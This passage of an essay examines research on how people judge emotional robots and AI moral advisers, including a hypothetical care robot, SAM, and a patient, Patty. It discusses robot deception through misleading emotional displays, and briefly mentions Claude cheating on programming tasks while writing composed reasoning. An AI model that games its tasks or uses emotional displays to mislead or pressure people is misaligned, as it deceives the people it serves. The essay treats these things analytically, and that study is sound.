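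Laakasuo then ran a larger test with 624 people and photographs of whole bodies. Each person saw a human or one of four robots, two of them creepy, that either sacrificed someone to save others or refused to. Participants rated the sacrifice as less moral when a creepy robot made it than when the human or a pleasant-looking robot did, but they rated refusal as more moral when a creepy robot refused. The two effects cancelled out, so appearance had no significant effect overall. Laakasuo had not predicted the result for refusals, and both effects only just reached significance.

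In a second experiment, 221 visitors to a public library in Finland saw computer-generated faces that ranged from human to robot. The face made no significant difference. Laakasuo points out that these images had not produced the ordinary uncanny valley in earlier research, so they were a poor test of the moral uncanny valley. He calls for independent replication, particularly of the larger study.

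The moral uncanny valley is therefore a fragile finding, and the experiments behind it varied the robots' appearance, not their emotion. Adjusting for how much mind participants saw in each robot barely changed the results, which gives little support to the idea that people dislike a creepy robot's decisions because it seems to have a mind. The cautious design choice is to have SAM express itself through a simple face that nobody would mistake for a person's.

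### Trust in advice

Most people in Bigman and Gray's experiment were happy for a doctor to take a computer's advice, but they might not trust its advice on moral questions. In four studies with 2,604 participants, published in 2025, Simon Myers and Jim Everett found that people trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones. Participants were especially wary of utilitarian advice, whether it came from a human or an AI, and they expected AI to be utilitarian. Even when they agreed with an AI's recommendation, they expected to disagree with the AI in future more often than with a human adviser.

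This seems to conflict with the driving experiments, in which people preferred the utilitarian choice, but people can approve of a decision without being willing to rely on whoever made it. Someone who would sacrifice a stranger for the greater good might also sacrifice you, so it makes sense to be wary of them even if you agree with them today. Myers and Everett varied the kind of adviser and its advice, but not its emotions. A compassionate manner might reassure people if they worry that a utilitarian adviser doesn't care about them, but it wouldn't help if they object to utilitarianism itself.

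An emotional manner may also suit some situations better than others. Dolan (2026), in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*, reports on a study of chatbots by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao. They concluded that people's trust in a chatbot depended on how well its communication style matched the seriousness of the situation and the ethical choice it made, and that neither friendliness nor logic was enough by itself. A cheerful SAM might therefore suit a conversation about a missed vitamin, but not one in which it tells Patty that she needs an operation.

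People's opinions of moral advice also change with what they believe about its source. In 2024 Eyal Aharoni and colleagues had 299 American adults rate written moral evaluations without saying who had produced them. Participants rated a language model's evaluations above those written by humans on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. When the researchers then revealed that a computer had written some of the passages, participants identified which ones more accurately than chance. The ratings show that people can trust a machine's moral reasoning, at least when they don't know that a machine produced it.

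The same pattern is even clearer for comforting messages. Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak (2024) distinguished between who wrote a supportive message and who participants thought had written it. Messages from an AI made people feel more heard than messages from humans did, but people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the message. Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies with 6,282 people, in which an AI wrote all the replies. People found the replies more empathic and supportive when they were labeled as human-written. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling and care.

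These experiments did not change the machine's internal state either, but they bear on emotion more directly than the trolley cases do. They kept the wording the same but changed the label, which changed readers' beliefs about whether anyone had felt anything. People seem to want the words to come with affective empathy. If Patty knew that SAM was a machine, a more sympathetic script would not fully satisfy her. She might mind less if she thought SAM felt something, but researchers would have to test that, and Bigman and Gray's result with an emotional voice is discouraging.

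### Which feelings people want robots to have

In *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots*, Nääs, Thellman and Ziemke (2025) asked people what abilities they would like a robot to have, rather than measuring their reactions to one. Each of the 271 Swedish-speaking participants imagined a robot surgeon, soldier, cleaner, companion, teacher or waiter, and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how much they wanted it to have each of 12 abilities. Six abilities belonged to agency, such as reasoning logically and understanding a person's goals, and six belonged to experience, such as feeling happy or feeling pain.

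| Robot | Average wish for agency | Average wish for experience |
|---|---|---|
| Companion | about 73 | 41.6 |
| Cleaner | 58.5 | about 25 |
| Surgeon, soldier, teacher and waiter | 68.9 to 75.6 | 24.9 to 28.6 |

Survey participants wanted every kind of robot to think much more than to feel. The companion was a partial exception, but its average for feeling was still below the middle of the scale. Women wanted slightly more feeling than men did (33 to 27), and people with no education in computer science wanted more than those with some (31 to 25). Most participants were students aged 25 or under, so the results are weak evidence of what elderly patients want from a robot in their home.

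Of the 84 useful comments from participants, 46 asked for a robot without feelings. One person said that robots with an emotional life "stop being robots at that point". Others found the idea frightening or unnecessary. Seven people wanted the robot to understand human feelings without having its own, including one who wanted a surgical robot to know how much pain an operation would cause. This understanding is called cognitive empathy, and a robot that treats Patty's fear as a fact about the situation would have it.

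This is the most direct evidence against the claim that people prefer emotional machines, but Nääs and colleagues did not ask about the emotions that matter most here, such as guilt and compassion. The six feelings they asked about were happiness, pleasure, pain, panic, love for specific people and intense urges. They counted praising moral actions and disapproving of immoral ones as agency. Few patients would want any surgeon to panic or have intense urges, but they might still want a robot to feel bad about hurting people.

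Participants also only imagined the robots they judged. Living with an emotional robot for a year might make people more or less accepting of it, but none of the experiments above lasted long enough to test this.

### Popular choices and right ones

Even if people did accept emotional machines more readily, that would not show that the machines made better choices. Of the 51 participants who ranked six versions of Headleand's crowds, 23 found the emotional egoists the most believable and only 2 chose the emotional altruists. One participant found the altruists unrealistic because "they didn't protect themselves". When 78 other people compared the three emotional crowds with one that had neither ethics nor emotions, the egoists came first again. The egoists ran for the exits and left the injured behind, which may well be realistic but is not how a rescue robot should behave.

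People can also refuse a better decision-maker. In Bigman and Gray's experiment with separate ratings, participants did not find a computer with a 95% success rate more permissible than a doctor with a 75% success rate. Over 1,000 operations like Jason's, a hospital that followed the ratings and used the doctor would accept 250 failures instead of 50. It might have reasons to do so, such as wanting someone it can hold responsible, but the ratings would not be evidence that the doctor was right more often.

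Approval also shifts with features that have no obvious moral relevance. If people judge the same sacrifice more harshly when the robot making it has a creepy face, their rating of either the creepy robot or the pleasant one is mistaken. A company that trained SAM to maximise patients' approval could raise its score by improving its face without changing its decisions.

Acceptance is still worth measuring, because a robot can't remind Patty of anything if she won't keep it in her flat. Her trust also affects what SAM should do, since pressing a patient may work only if the patient trusts it. People may also have a right to refuse machine judges, even ones that would judge well. These are reasons to consider public attitudes when deciding where to use a machine. But to find out whether its moral judgements are correct, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on how much people like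 it.

### Displays that mislead

A designer who wants people to accept a machine can make it display emotion without giving it the corresponding internal state. SAM could sigh, lower its eyes and say it was sorry, even if nothing in its program worked like regret. The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the main objection to such machines in a 2002 paper on robot pets. He argued that people who benefit greatly from a robot companion must be deluding themselves about what it is, and that encouraging this is wrong even if it makes them happy. On his view, SAM's sympathy comforts Patty because she is mistaken about what SAM is.

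One reply is that people enjoy puppets and films without believing that the characters are real. Patty may know that SAM is a machine and still like its manner. Coeckelbergh's argument about appearances also supports this reply, because people cannot inspect one another's feelings either. But an audience can leave the theatre, whereas SAM speaks to Patty every day about her health. Scheutz saw signs of attachment even to robot vacuum cleaners, which do not display affection. A patient with dementia may not be able to keep in mind that a machine's affection is simulated.

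John Danaher, another philosopher, distinguished three kinds of robotic deception in 2020. A robot can mislead people about the outside world, for example by falsely telling Patty that her doctor has called. It can also signal a feeling or ability it lacks, or hide an ability it has. Danaher thinks hiding an ability is the most serious kind and can amount to betrayal. He doubts that signalling a missing feeling is really deception if the robot behaves consistently enough. He would worry less about SAM's sad eyes than about whether they distract Patty from a microphone that records her for the robot's manufacturer.

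His view suggests a practical test of whether a robot's emotional display accurately predicts what the robot will do. When the SAM with a guilt variable apologises for making Patty cry, the apology gives her some true information, because that SAM will be slower to press her in the afternoon. If another SAM plays the same apology and presses her just as hard an hour later, it has misled her about how it will treat her, whatever either robot feels. Engineers could measure this by checking how often SAM's behaviour changes after it apologises. The test also detects displays that are too calm, such as the composed reasoning Claude wrote while cheating on its programming tasks.

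A display can pass this test and still impose on people. They connect the ability to feel with a right to decent treatment, so a robot that looks hurt puts pressure on them to consider its interests. Some of Nääs and colleagues' participants did so even for imaginary robots. One compared owning a robot with emotions to owning a slave, and another did not want a cleaning robot to suffer unnecessarily. If SAM looks miserable whenever Patty refuses a pill, she may swallow it for SAM's sake. If SAM feels nothing, she will have given up her own choice without sparing anyone pain. This is a reason to be stricter about displays of distress than about displays of friendliness.

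Removing all expression also has drawbacks, as Scheutz's affect dilemma suggests. One of Nääs and colleagues' participants worried that people would mistreat a service robot that could not express negative emotions. Expression can also be useful when it accurately reflects the robot's situation. A SAM that sounds hesitant when it is unsure of a dose gives Patty a good reason to ring the pharmacist.

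The obvious remedy is to tell people what is behind the display. SAM could tell Patty that it has no feelings as far as anyone knows, but that it keeps track of when it has upset her and becomes gentler afterwards. She could then use the display without being fooled by it. However, the studies of labelled messages suggest that this would make SAM's sympathy less comforting, so its manufacturer has a reason to make the explanation easy to miss. A company that reports how warmly patients respond to its emotional robot should also report what those patients believed the robot felt.
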